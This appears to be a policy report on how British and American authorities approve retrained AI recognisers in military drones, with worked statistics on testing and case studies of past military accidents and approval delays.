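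Whether version 12 needs a new autonomy review depends on how the navy uses the aircraft. While a sailor picks every target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, and version 12, like version 11, doesn't need an American senior review. If the navy has approval to let the aircraft hunt by itself along a coast, officials must compare the new version with that approval. Stripes are arguably a new enemy countermeasure, though a broadly worded approval might already cover repainting. A seventh type of boat would change the target set and probably require a new review before development and another before fielding. The directive doesn't define how much difference is "substantial" or specify whether new weights alone count as a change to the algorithms.

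In Britain, a material change would also mean repeating the ethical risk assessment. In either country, a test showing that sailors catch version 11's false marks is weak evidence that they will catch version 12's if those look more convincing. Testers should therefore plant some of version 12's own mistakes when they test the sailors again.

The new pictures come from waters where the enemy operates, so the cyber reviewer has the unusual worry that the enemy could deliberately mislead the labellers. An enemy who guessed that the navy was collecting pictures could paint a few fishing boats in the same stripes, hoping that a hurried labeller would mark them as attack boats. JSP 936 requires teams to establish and record where their training and test data came from, which would help a reviewer trace the pictures but wouldn't by itself reveal a wrong label.

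American operational testers have more specific rules. The Department of Defense requires that changes made after the first operational trials be tested, with automated tools where feasible, to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. The testers also look for new *operating states*, the distinct conditions a weapon can be in, such as searching, diving or returning. Version 12 has the same states as version 11. If the team added a "possible decoy" label that made the aircraft circle for a second look, circling would be a new state and would need its own tests. If a change alters the possible transitions between states, the whole weapon may need a new operational test.

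### When reviews are slower than releases

In a hypothetical example, three of these reviews take 30 days for aviation, 45 for explosives and 90 for autonomy, while the software team produces a new version every 14 days.

| | One review after another | All three at once |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the navy can use version 12 | 165 | 90 |
| Newer versions ready by then | 11 | 6 |
| Newest version by then | 23 | 18 |
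| Days until a replacement for version 12 arrives | 330 | 180 |

The bottom row assumes that the team submits its newest version as soon as the navy receives the previous one. An enemy can repaint a boat in an afternoon, but with reviews in sequence, a sailor could be using a model that is nearly 11 months old.

Reviewing in parallel wastes more work than reviewing in sequence when a review fails. Suppose the explosives reviewers discover the late aborts on the last day of their 45, and the team fixes the fault overnight. If all three reviews start again, the parallel route takes 135 days in total. In sequence, the same discovery comes on day 75, and a complete restart brings the total to 240 days. The parallel route is still much faster, but the autonomy reviewers have spent 45 days on a version that nobody will use. An office with three qualified people might reasonably refuse to review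 in parallel.

Parallel review also takes as long as the slowest reviewer. If the aviation office cut its review time from 30 days to one, version 12 would still arrive on day 90. To approve every version before the next appeared, all three reviewers would have to finish within 14 days.

A navy doesn't necessarily need every version of the recogniser. A new one every three months could be enough, particularly if the changes are small improvements. The delay is a problem when a version fixes a dangerous fault. If version 13 corrects a tendency to mark hospital ships, the sailors have to keep using an approved version with that fault, or stop using the aircraft, until the review of version 13 is finished.

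### Keeping the model away from dangerous functions

One remedy is to design the weapon so that retraining affects as little of the approved evidence as possible. If the autopilot, the monitor and the fuze do not depend on the recogniser, their reviewers can approve the aircraft with any recogniser that fits the same interface. JSP 936 encourages this by requiring teams to consider how the wider system will handle AI failures.

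The late aborts came from a hidden dependence of the fuze's safety on when a trained model lost confidence. The navy could remove this dependence by forbidding any abort after the fuze arms, but a sailor who spotted a mistake in the last three seconds could then do nothing about it. Or it could let the aircraft break off late and ditch in the sea, well away from the ship. Either rule would work the same way whichever version of the software was installed.

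Engineers also have to reserve enough of the computer's capacity for the autopilot and the monitor, so that a larger model can't take what they need. They should set a limit on how often the monitor may have to step in, and send any version that exceeds it to the aviation reviewer.

Separation does much less to protect fishing boats. The navy bought the recogniser to tell civilian boats from attack boats, and that task is itself safety-critical. A radar check on each boat's length helps, but every retraining can still change which fishing boats the recogniser mistakes for attack boats.

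### Agreeing in advance what may change

Authorities can also approve a range of future versions along with the current one. Existing rules are compatible with this. An American autonomous weapon needs no new senior review while an earlier approval covers it. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority already lets approved companies release Minor changes, and JSP 936 requires procedures for keeping a system acceptable when its owners intend to modify it.

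For the recogniser, an agreement might look like this:

| The programme may release | The authorities must review |
|---|---|
| New training pictures of the six listed boat types | A seventh type |
| New weights in the same network, with the same outputs | A new output that changes what the aircraft does |
| Retraining for new paint or canopies | Use at night or in busier waters |
| Updates on the approved camera and computer | A new camera or processor |

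Each release would also have to pass agreed tests, with separate pass marks for haze, dusk and tall-masted boats. The old version should stay available so that a ship can switch back to it within minutes.

The list controls what the team changes but only loosely controls how the model behaves, so the authorities must rely mainly on the tests. The tests must also compare each version with the one the authorities originally approved. If the agreement lets each version's miss rate for attack boats be up to 0.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, every version could pass, yet after a year of 26 releases the recogniser's miss rate could be 5.2 points higher than when the authorities approved it.

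An agreement with one authority is of limited use unless the others join it. If the aviation and autonomy reviewers accept the table above but the explosives reviewers want to see every version, each release still waits 45 days. It could be worse if each authority had a different list, because the programme could release only what all three allowed. The explosives reviewers may have good reason to want to see every version, because they have just learned that pictures of boats can affect their warhead.

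### Standing test sets

Much of the delay comes from arranging tests, particularly at sea. An independent team could keep a set of recorded encounters hidden from the developers and run every new version through it overnight. The set would need at least 2,995 civilian encounters to rule out a false-mark rate of 1 in 1,000.

Repeated testing gives bad versions repeated chances to pass. Suppose the team submits 26 versions in a year, each to a fresh test, and each is bad enough to have only a 1 in 20 chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. If every test instead uses the same pictures, and none of them shows a green trawler, the tests will miss poor performance on green trawlers in every version. The developers also learn something from each result, even if they only hear "pass" or "fail", and may gradually fit the model to the test.

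The testers can limit this by replacing some of the pictures every few months, keeping others in reserve for major releases, and counting failed attempts as well as passes. They need new pictures anyway, because pictures taken before the enemy painted stripes on its boats can't be used to test how the software handles striped boats.

Testers can also use the recordings in a way that needs far fewer labels, by running versions 11 and 12 on the same pictures and examining only those where the two disagree. Suppose the ships have recorded 50,000 encounters and the versions give different answers on 40. People examine those 40 and find that version 12 has corrected 31 errors and introduced nine. They can then check whether the nine new errors have anything in common. If all nine involve tall-masted fishing boats, the release should probably stop, even though the total number of errors has fallen.

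This method can't find mistakes that both versions share. Recordings also become unreliable once the new version would have steered the aircraft differently, because the camera would then have seen something else. An update that only changes marks on a sailor's screen is therefore easier to test this way than one that guides the aircraft's dive.

### Credit for a good record

If version 11 of a system has worked safely for years, it seems wasteful to ignore that record when judging version 12. Statisticians have methods, often called conservative Bayesian inference, for giving a changed system some credit for its predecessor's record. Broadly, these methods combine the old record with the probability that the new version is no worse, and make pessimistic assumptions about everything else.

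Suppose version 11 has met 2,995 civilian boats without a false mark. If the testers began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance that it wrongly marks the next one is 1 in 2,997. Let *q* be the probability that version 12 is no worse than version 11. If it is worse, assume that it marks every fishing boat it sees. The chance of a false mark on version 12's next civilian boat is then at most:

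*q* × 1/2,997 + (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 99%, this comes to about 1 in 97. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt about the update, so even a million more successes for version 11 would hardly change it.

A short new test helps far more, because it would quickly reveal a recogniser that marked every fishing boat. Suppose version 12 completes 300 new encounters without a false mark. The pessimistic assumption must now be a failure rate that could plausibly have produced that result, such as about 1 in 250.

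| Probability that version 12 is no worse | Chance of a false mark, before new tests | After 300 new encounters without one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 97 | About 1 in 3,200 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 2,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | About 1 in 800 |

Without credit for version 11, the same 300 encounters would give about 1 in 300. The old record therefore helps a great deal, provided that the team can defend its value for *q*. The best evidence for that value is the history of earlier updates. If thorough tests found that two of the last 20 versions were worse than their predecessors, 90% is reasonable. A team on its second update has little such history and must rely mostly on its own judgement.

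Credit also depends on conditions staying the same. The enemy's new paint may have no effect on the fishing fleet, so version 11's record with fishing boats is still relevant, at least if the fleet and the season are similar. Its record of finding attack boats predates the new paint, and the navy retrained the recogniser because that record was no longer a good guide.

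## Has divided responsibility caused delays or accidents?

Critics say that requiring approval from several authorities keeps useful equipment from the forces for too long, and that hazards go unaddressed because each authority assumes another has dealt with them. Both complaints could be true, but they need different evidence. Measuring delay requires knowing when each authority received a complete application and when it answered. To show that a hazard went unaddressed in this way, investigators have to find an accident that a gap between two authorities helped cause, rather than one caused only by a bad decision within a single authority.

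The causes of even a single delay are easy to confuse. Suppose the example aircraft reaches the fleet 20 months late. The camera company delivered 12 months late. The explosives reviewers then found that the fuze could arm before an aborted dive, and correcting it took five months. The reviews took another three. The fuze company might blame regulation for eight months of the delay, while an auditor who counted the fuze as a design fault would attribute only three to regulation. Without any reviews, the aircraft would have arrived eight months sooner, but its warhead could have been armed when it returned to the ship.

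Neither the British nor the American government appears to publish a breakdown like this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### The British review of drone rules

In December 2025 Armed Forces Minister Al Carns agreed in the House of Commons that regulation was holding back uncrewed systems. "Enough is enough when it comes to regulation," he said, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain to buy thousands of drones and vows faster rollout*. On 20 February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began collecting evidence on the issue through its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence*, giving companies and others three weeks to respond.

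The ministry's Defence Industrial Strategy had called for rules "as permissive and simple as possible", so that companies could deliver and expand quickly. Officials acknowledged that safety was imperative and that defence already enjoys substantial regulatory freedoms. They put the complexity down to fast-changing technology and to the overlap between civilian and military regulation, and didn't mention overlap among the military's own regulators. They asked six questions, which in short were:

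- Do the current rules let your organisation, and the country, achieve their aims?
- When have the rules cost you an unreasonable amount of time or money?
- When have they limited your ability to compete?
- What legal or practical obstacles affect testing, trials and deployment?
- Which changes are most necessary?
- How could the government get results from its investment in autonomy faster?

Asking for examples is a reasonable way to find bad rules but a poor way to measure how much delay they cause. Officials left commercial and procurement rules to other reviews, so the answers can't easily be compared with the time spent awarding contracts, which can also take months. Nobody asked for examples of an approval that caught a dangerous fault, and a company with one would have had little reason to volunteer it.

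The ministry doesn't appear to have published the responses or any findings. When the shadow defence secretary asked in July how approvals affected testing, minister Luke Pollard pointed to the review and to a bill that would create regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can run supervised trials under relaxed rules (UK Defence Journal, *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*). The government went further in the October Budget. Browning (2026), in *Defence takes focus in UK Budget’s £400m drone commitment*, reported that it would set up a drone regulation unit led by the ministry and legislate for a "regulatory carve-out" for products like drones. The government hadn't yet explained how the unit would work or which rules it might change, and it appears to have chosen this remedy without publishing evidence of the size of the problem. An MP's proposed clause would require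 the Secretary of State to publish a review of the rules every year, including any barriers to timely testing (TheyWorkForYou).

Some obstacles are on the civilian side. In the December debate the Conservative MP Rebecca Smith, whose constituency hosts many marine autonomy firms, argued that the Workboat Code of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the civil regulator, was stopping autonomous vessels from getting a licence in British waters. The navy's own uncrewed vessels operate under military regulations, as Pollard confirmed in September, although Allison (2026) reported in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* that the ministry was still working with the Defence Maritime Regulator on how to classify them. A boat might therefore be unable to sail until the navy owns it. That would hurt small companies most, because they need to test before they have a military customer.

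The government has also claimed that dealing with several regulators itself causes delays. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Red tape to be slashed for British robotics and defence innovators* gives the example of a company building autonomous inspection drones, which might need separate approvals for aviation, data protection and the safety rules of a particular industry. It says this could take months. The example is plausible, but it is civilian and includes no company name or dates.

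The military air regulator disputes that it is an obstacle. Commodore Neil Mathieson, its head of regulation and certification, told a conference in October that his organisation had always found "a route to yes" for an uncrewed system. He added that only one of the roughly 180 uncrewed systems in British service, the large MQ-9B that flies as Protector, holds a certificate (Allison, 2026, *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator*). Royal Navy Captain Joe Dransfield explains in *Drone Regulations* that the regulator began building separate rules for uncrewed aircraft over a decade ago and scaled them to the risk.

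If 179 of the 180 systems never went through full certification, it can't have delayed them. They did need lighter approvals, but Mathieson gave no figures for how long those took. His record also leaves out any company that gave up before applying. Avoiding full certification may become harder. Certifying the Protector took sustained work by the manufacturer and by military and civil regulators, and Mathieson expects large uncrewed aircraft that share airspace with airliners to need the same standard. He sees no demand for that from the forces yet, but a fellow panellist expected it at the start of next year.

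### What the safety regulator found about delay

The Defence Safety Authority's inspectors find delays in approvals, and in their annual reports to the Secretary of State they mostly attribute them to a lack of qualified people. The *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2024* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025, describes a bottleneck at the Naval Authority, which certifies the ministry's ships. Staff had left, projects had asked for certificates at short notice, and other projects had fallen behind as a result. The bottleneck arose inside a single authority, and merging that authority with another would not bring the staff back or make projects apply earlier.

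The same year's inspections gave some direct evidence of the effects of divided responsibility. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's buying organisation, had taken on technologies that cut across the traditional fields. Dealing with several regulators had become more complicated, so its staff needed more training and were harder to use efficiently. The Authority did not quantify these effects. It also found that risk owners were sometimes too cautious, even though they already had the power to accept more risk for operational reasons. Changing who approves equipment won't help much if the approvers are reluctant to use that power.

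A year later the Defence Safety Authority argued almost the opposite of what the government had. In its *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026), it warned about organisations that speed up the purchase of new technology or try to bypass the usual checks, often with little experience of safety work. They identify too few hazards beforehand, and equipment that doesn't comply with the law enters service. Teams without enough money or people then have to fix it, which raises costs, causes delays and restricts how the forces can use the equipment. This is what happens in the invented example when the navy skips the explosives review, receives the aircraft eight months early and then has to ban it from ships.

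The Authority didn't name the programmes or measure the delays, and a regulator has an obvious interest in showing that avoiding regulators saves nothing in the long run. Still, its inspectors see equipment after it enters service, and the companies answering the ministry's questions often don't.

It also described a quick approval, in which the Military Aviation Authority gave part of the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command a special sandbox clearance that let it test and field new small drones rapidly. The Authority attributed this to sustained contact between the command's board and the regulator. This suggests an existing regulator can move fast for a customer who comes early and stays in contact. It is doubtful that it could do so for every customer, because the Authority also reported that many organisations new to drones don't know aviation rules and have weak internal checks,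 which leaves regulators with more work.

### What American auditors blame

US auditors have looked at far more programmes, and they rarely give approvals as the main reason for delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes and found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. The congressional auditors blamed over-optimistic schedules and immature technology. Of 40 programmes that entered the rapid prototyping and fielding routes between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. The auditors recommended that such programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

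Orca, a very large uncrewed submarine that Boeing is building to lay mines, is the clearest uncrewed example. Defense Daily's *GAO Shows More Orca XLUUV Delays* puts its delay at about five years. In 2022, when Orca was about three years late, GAO traced the problem to manufacturing difficulties, including with the batteries, and to the Navy's failure to make Boeing show it was ready to build the vehicles. These were design and supplier problems, and even immediate safety approval would have saved little time because there was no finished submarine to approve.

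It is harder to tell whether divided responsibility delayed other programmes. The Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft that refuels others in flight, has fallen two and a half years behind schedule, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, but the length of the delay doesn't show what caused it.

Approvals do feature in one of GAO's cases, the VC-25B, a crewed presidential aircraft with no known connection to AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported that, as of last October, the Air Force had approved only seven of about 80 certification plans. The programme was also changing its test plan so that the Air Force could take over airworthiness certification from the FAA, the civil regulator, which officials expected to give them more flexibility over technical problems. Two possible certifiers and many unapproved plans match what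 critics of divided authority describe, but approvals could be few because officials were slow or because the company submitted its plans late. Officials named the short time left for testing as the biggest risk.

GAO's findings can't be assumed to apply to small drones, because GAO chose the programmes it studied for their size and cost. In the hypothetical case where three reviews ran in parallel, they took 90 days, which is about 2% of a 12-year programme. If a company can design and build a drone in six months, the same reviews make up a third of the time needed to get it to the troops. Drone makers may therefore be right that approvals are their main problem, even though auditors are right that approvals explain little of the delay to submarines and presidential aircraft. Nobody appears to have audited enough small drone programmes to know.

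### The Chinooks that could not fly in cloud

In Britain's best-documented case of a failed approval, the forces couldn't use working helicopters that the government already owned. In 1995 the Ministry of Defence ordered eight Chinook Mk3s for special forces, at a cost of about £259 million, and Boeing delivered them in 2001. The cockpit combined older instruments with new digital displays, and its software was unusual enough that British airworthiness officials needed to examine how the developers had written and checked it.

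The ministry couldn't show that the flight instruments met its own standards because the contract hadn't required Boeing to supply the evidence, according to a 2008 report by the National Audit Office, which audits the British government. Pilots could fly the helicopters only on cloudless days, above 500 feet, navigating by landmarks, which made them useless for special forces, who fly low at night. The ministry spent years planning an upgrade, abandoned it in 2007, and decided to refit the helicopters to an older standard that it already knew how to approve. The auditors expected the total cost to exceed £422 million, or more than £50 million for each helicopter.

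There was no AI on board, only conventional software. With a trained model, the missing evidence would have been even harder to recreate.

The auditors blamed the contract and the slow attempts at repair, not the number of bodies that had to agree. A single authority applying the same standard would also have refused to approve the helicopters. Divided responsibility still played some part, because the people who wrote the contract and the people who would later judge the software evidently hadn't agreed what the contract needed to contain. A single organisation might have noticed the omission in 1995, or it might have been tempted to approve the helicopters too readily in 2001. Nobody found a software fault that would have caused a crash, so the ministry may have grounded eight safe helicopters for most of a decade.

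Keeping the helicopters grounded also created risks. Special forces crews had to use existing Chinooks with an interim kit for night flying, which the auditors thought increased the risk. Graham Booth, a witness before a UK Parliament committee, complained that in 15 years in defence he had never seen anyone consider the risk of doing nothing. He was exaggerating, but the Chinook illustrates his point. An airworthiness official who refuses clearance is responsible for the helicopter under review, but not for whatever the crews fly instead.

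### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could reach an airfield, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed or leaked into a compartment where it touched a very hot air duct.

The danger came from the combination of three design decisions, made years apart and for different purposes. The original designers put a hot duct close to the fuel system. A modification in the 1970s added another hot duct to the same compartment. During the Falklands War in 1982, engineers hurriedly fitted in-flight refuelling equipment, which made a fuel overflow more likely. The example aircraft's abort rule and fuze create the same kind of problem in combination.

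The ministry had a chance to find it. Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer whom the government appointed to investigate, examined what each of them did in *The Nimrod Review* (2009):

| Organisation | Job | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Analyse the hazards | It left about 40% of them open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry |
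| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Manage the work and decide on the remaining hazards | It rated the fire hazard as tolerable on inadequate grounds |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Advise independently | It supported the result without properly checking the work |

The Nimrod fire is probably the best evidence for the complaint about hazards. On paper, three organisations had dealt with the fire risk, and each could be reassured by the involvement of the other two. Everybody also tended to assume the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. But the fire required an unusual combination of events, and little in the record pointed to it.

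Haddon-Cave's explanation went beyond the three organisations. In his review, subtitled "A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities", he also criticised years of cuts and reorganisation that had distracted the ministry and diluted responsibility for airworthiness. He recommended a single independent regulator for military flying, and in 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, a serious attempt to fix divided responsibility by concentrating it.

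The Nimrod accident did not involve AI, and it gives only limited support for merging regulators. The three organisations were a contractor, a customer and an adviser working on the same safety case, not rival regulators with overlapping powers. Any of them could have caught the fault by doing its own job well, and a merged regulator could have accepted the same poor safety case. No one can say how many accidents the new regulator has prevented, because the aircraft and their missions have also changed.

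### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot is a ground-based system that can track and classify aircraft and missiles, and recommend or carry out an engagement. Its classification software used rules written by engineers, not a trained model. It is still the closest of these cases to an AI weapon, because the system misclassified a friendly aircraft and people acted on that classification.

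The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found several causes. The Patriot software used broad criteria for recognising missiles that home in on radars, based on weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The returning Tornado met these criteria. The battery was operating alone, without the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the sky. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered an electronic challenge with a friendly code, had probably failed. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. They believed a missile was coming at them and had very little time to decide whether to fire.

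A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign and published a summary in 2005. It criticised a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks, and crews trained to trust the software. In this war, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system wrongly classified 1 in 10,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would report about four false missiles over those sorties, nearly half the number of real attacks. A battery commander who sees "missile" on the screen therefore can't assume that the classification is almost certainly right.

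The task force also found that the electronic identification system had worked badly in earlier exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. This hazard did involve more than one organisation. Identification only works if the equipment on the aircraft, the equipment at the battery and the codes on both sides agree, and in the Tornado's case these belonged to the armed forces of two countries. Either force could improve its own part without making the whole system reliable.

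However, neither inquiry set out to judge the approval process. The investigators blamed software criteria, training, communications, procedures and equipment. The shootings do not show whether a single approving authority would have demanded better identification, since people already knew about the weakness and the will to pay for a solution seems to have been lacking. Two shootings in a few weeks of war are also too few to give a reliable failure rate. They do support testing the operator, the software and the other side's equipment together, which a review of any single component would not have done.

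### The cartridge at Fort Polk

A more recent accident involved an explosive device on a small drone, a combination the Pentagon now wants in large numbers. CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards* reports that the device went off inside a building at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, while a Special Forces soldier was trying to disconnect it. The soldier suffered concussion and cuts to the arm and face, and soon returned to duty. The device was an XM183 "MiniBlast", a pyrotechnic cartridge that imitates battlefield explosions in training.

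An explosive safety specialist at the base with more than 20 years of experience set out the likely causes in a March 2026 memorandum. The trigger may have been static electricity or radio energy. A badly secured relay switch may have let current run through the drone's carbon-fibre frame. Those parts aren't hazardous individually, and it looks very much like the hazard came from combining them. The Army had never given the cartridge a full material release, its formal check on new equipment. The specialist wrote that people were ignoring "basic explosive safety principles" because of the Pentagon's rush over drones, and predicted more accidents.

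Colonel Allie Scott of the Army's Special Operations Command confirmed that the memorandum was genuine, but told CBS that the specialist's comments appeared to be opinion and not based on fact. That is a fair objection to the general claim, since one detonation can't show that the whole department is ignoring safety, but it doesn't address the specific claims about the switch, the frame and the missing release.

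CBS doesn't mention AI. The specialist blamed haste more than divided authority, and his explanation of the detonation is a suspicion, not the finding of a full investigation. It is also unclear whether obtaining the missing release would have prevented the accident. Earlier assessors had already noted that the cartridge could ignite by accident and throw out dangerous fragments, so a full review might only have repeated what the Army knew. Or the reviewers might have asked what happens when somebody wires the cartridge to a conductive frame.

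### The balloons near El Paso

On 9 February 2026, US border officers at Fort Bliss in Texas fired a military laser at metallic party balloons that they had mistaken for drug cartel drones. The officers hadn't coordinated the firing with the FAA, which temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso International Airport the next day. *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, gives this account and reports no injuries or damage to aircraft.

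Four bodies shared responsibility for this decision. The Pentagon owned the laser, a 20-kilowatt weapon called LOCUST, and Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved lending it the month before. The Army ran the base, Customs and Border Protection supplied the people who fired the laser, and the FAA was responsible for the civil aircraft nearby. Hegseth's approval evidently didn't settle who had to warn the FAA. Of the cases here, this one best fits the complaint about gaps between authorities, and it could have happened even with sound engineering.

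This case also has the thinnest evidence. The White House and Congress became involved, but no public inquiry appears to have assigned blame, and there is no sign in the column that AI chose or identified the targets. The gap was in permission to use the laser on a particular day, and its technical approval may have been sound. An agreement listing who must be told before anyone fires would probably have prevented the incident without changing any safety authority.

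On the day of the airspace closure, the Pentagon also announced that it had replaced about ten memoranda on drone defence with a single one that gave base commanders more discretion, including beyond the fence line. Simplifying the military's rules may well help a commander under attack, but it doesn't bring the civil regulator into the discussion.

### Gaps that inspectors find before an accident

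Accidents are rare, so routine inspections are a useful second source of evidence on hazards. The Defence Safety Authority's inspectors often find that nobody clearly owns a risk. In the year to March 2026, they concluded that safety failures came mostly from people applying existing policy badly, and much less from gaps in it. Typical problems were poor arguments about risk, unclear ownership and commanders who asked too few questions.

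One of their examples concerns uncrewed boats. In the team that buys maritime autonomous systems, inspectors raised six formal corrective actions over hazardous materials, immature checks and a shortage of skills. They connected these problems to a mismatch in authority, in which the people who controlled the demand for work, the staff and the checks didn't consistently have the power to deliver or oversee the work. The findings concern environmental protection rather than collision risk or AI, but they show that responsibility can be badly divided inside one organisation, even before an outside regulator is involved.

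This distinction weakens these cases as evidence against having several regulators. An official who has a duty to control a risk but lacks the budget to do so is in the same position whether one regulator inspects the work or eight do.

### Accidents that never happened

Approvals that prevent accidents leave little evidence that they did so. If explosives reviewers catch the example aircraft's fuze fault on paper, the programme will record a five-month delay and no accident. The company will remember the delay, but nobody will be able to prove that the warhead would have gone off or name the sailors it would have killed.

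The Military Aviation Authority's enforcement records have the same limitation. In the year to March 2026, the Authority found serious weaknesses in how some units managed their flying, and issued a notice that stopped all crewed flying at one of them. The statistics would look the same whether the notice prevented a crash or grounded pilots unnecessarily.

Death figures don't help much over short periods. The Authority lists three safety-related deaths of service personnel under investigation for 2024/25 and two for 2025/26, and it connects none of them with AI or uncrewed systems. If the underlying rate were steady at 2.5 deaths a year, chance alone would produce between zero and five deaths in about 96% of years. If a reform of approvals doubled the risk from drones, these totals might not show it for a long time, particularly while drones cause few of the deaths. An improvement would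 be just as hard to detect.

Minor accidents would be more informative because there are more of them, but they often go without a full inquiry. The Army's Combat Readiness Center, which leads the service's accident prevention, told CBS that nobody had asked it to investigate the Fort Polk detonation. To qualify for investigation, an accident has to cause a death, a permanent injury or a certain value of damage to equipment. A cartridge that goes off in a soldier's hands and causes only cuts and concussion does not qualify, even though another with the same switch and frame might do more serious harm.

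## Can one authority accept another's approval, or should one body decide?

One complaint about divided authority is that programmes have to prove the same thing several times. If the US Army has approved a weapon that the Navy also wants, the Navy's reviewers can ask for similar tests to their own standards. Under *reciprocity*, they use the Army's approval or test results instead of repeating the work. A government can go further and give the whole decision to one body.

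### What reciprocity needs

Suppose the maker of the example aircraft also sells an interceptor with the same airframe and a recogniser trained to tell drones from birds. The Army approves it for a desert base after the recogniser classifies 2,995 birds without mistaking any for a drone. The Navy then wants to use the interceptor to defend a harbour.

| What the Navy needs | Why it matters | What the Navy finds |
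|---|---|---|
| The same configuration | The Army's approval covers only the configuration it tested | The Army used a thermal camera, and the Navy has fitted the colour camera its crews already know |
| A comparable use | Evidence from one place may not apply in another | The harbour has gulls, ferries and ships' radars |
| Evidence its reviewers can read | A bare certificate hides the conditions of the tests | The Army's file has one overall score, with no count for each kind of bird |
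| A named owner of the remaining risk | Somebody with authority over the harbour has to accept the danger there | Nobody yet |

All four conditions fail, although both services would be buying a product with the same name.

The Navy can use the Army's evidence, but it has to decide for itself whether to accept the risk. The Army official who accepted the risk at the desert base has no authority over the harbour, may not know how many ferries cross it, and won't be held responsible for an accident there.

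Reciprocity works well for some evidence. The warhead's reaction to fire depends on the warhead itself, so Navy reviewers can probably accept the Army's fire tests as they stand. They would have to add tests of how ships' radars affect the fuze, because there were no ship radars at the desert base.

### When the model was tested on something else

Evidence about a trained model travels badly. Suppose that 40% of the birds in the harbour are gulls, and that the Army met none in the desert. If the recogniser mistakes 1 gull in 50 for a drone, and 1 other bird in 1,000, its error rate in the harbour is:

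0.6 × 1/1,000 + 0.4 × 1/50, or about 1 in 116

That is almost nine times worse than the Army's trials suggested, and each uncorrected error needlessly sends an interceptor low over a crowded harbour.

The Navy could keep the Army's result for other birds and test the recogniser only on gulls. If the recogniser identifies 299 gulls correctly in a row, the testers can rule out an error rate above 1 in 100 for gulls, and therefore above about 1 in 217 for the harbour as a whole. If only 5% of the birds were gulls, the same 299 trials would rule out an overall rate above about 1 in 690. Reciprocity therefore saves the most testing when the new conditions make up a small part of the new use.

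The camera is a bigger problem because it changes every picture. A bird that appeared as a warm spot in the Army's thermal pictures may be a dark shape against bright cloud in the Navy's. None of the 2,995 trials used pictures like that, so the Navy can't count any of them until somebody shows that the change of camera doesn't matter. The Navy's reviewers could check this quickly by running the model on a few hundred recordings from the new camera before deciding how much of the Army's file to accept.

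The targets can differ too. A model that learned to recognise quadcopters over a desert may miss a fixed-wing drone coming in over the sea, and nobody at the harbour would notice the failure until a drone got through.

In JSP 936, its rules on AI, the UK Ministry of Defence warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside the operating context it was designed for, or guarantee that it will be error-free inside it. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, made a similar point about equipment in general: "What works in Alaska may not work in Arizona" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*). Nobody appears to have published figures on how much worse military models perform outside their intended context, so reviewers cannot apply a standard adjustment and need to test each case.

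### The counter-drone memorandum

The most ambitious official attempt at reciprocity covers equipment for finding and stopping drones. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a five-page memorandum on it on 28 September 2026 and issued a corrected copy on 5 November. The rules below come from the department's press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer carried, and from a summary by ExecutiveGov.

| Subject | Rule |
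|---|---|
| Weapons safety | Once a system has passed, a service may review it again only if the configuration or use case is different, or if a material change "creates a new risk" |
| Earlier approvals in general | Officials must use the existing documents if another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use case, test result or safety measure |
| Incomplete evidence | If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials give an interim approval with conditions or a time limit |
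| Delay | Officials treat it as an operational risk, and commanders weigh it alongside the risk of using the system |
| Refusal | The official signs an explanation, which goes to the task force |
| No answer | After 30 days, the person who asked notifies the secretary's office |
| Legal review | Lawyers generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need |
| Cyber authorisation | Officials set up one process for the whole department within 30 days, to approve tested systems in days or weeks instead of months |

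Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, doesn't need an extensive legal review. Hegseth did not change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone equipment.

Much of the coordination falls to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which Hegseth set up in August 2025 to lead the Pentagon's work on small drones. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), the task force will store technical data, "common hazard assessments", approved safety measures and intelligence about threats. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because reviewers can't rely on evidence they have never seen. If the Navy could open the Army's file on the interceptor, it would see that gulls were missing, provided that the Army had recorded which birds the interceptor encountered.

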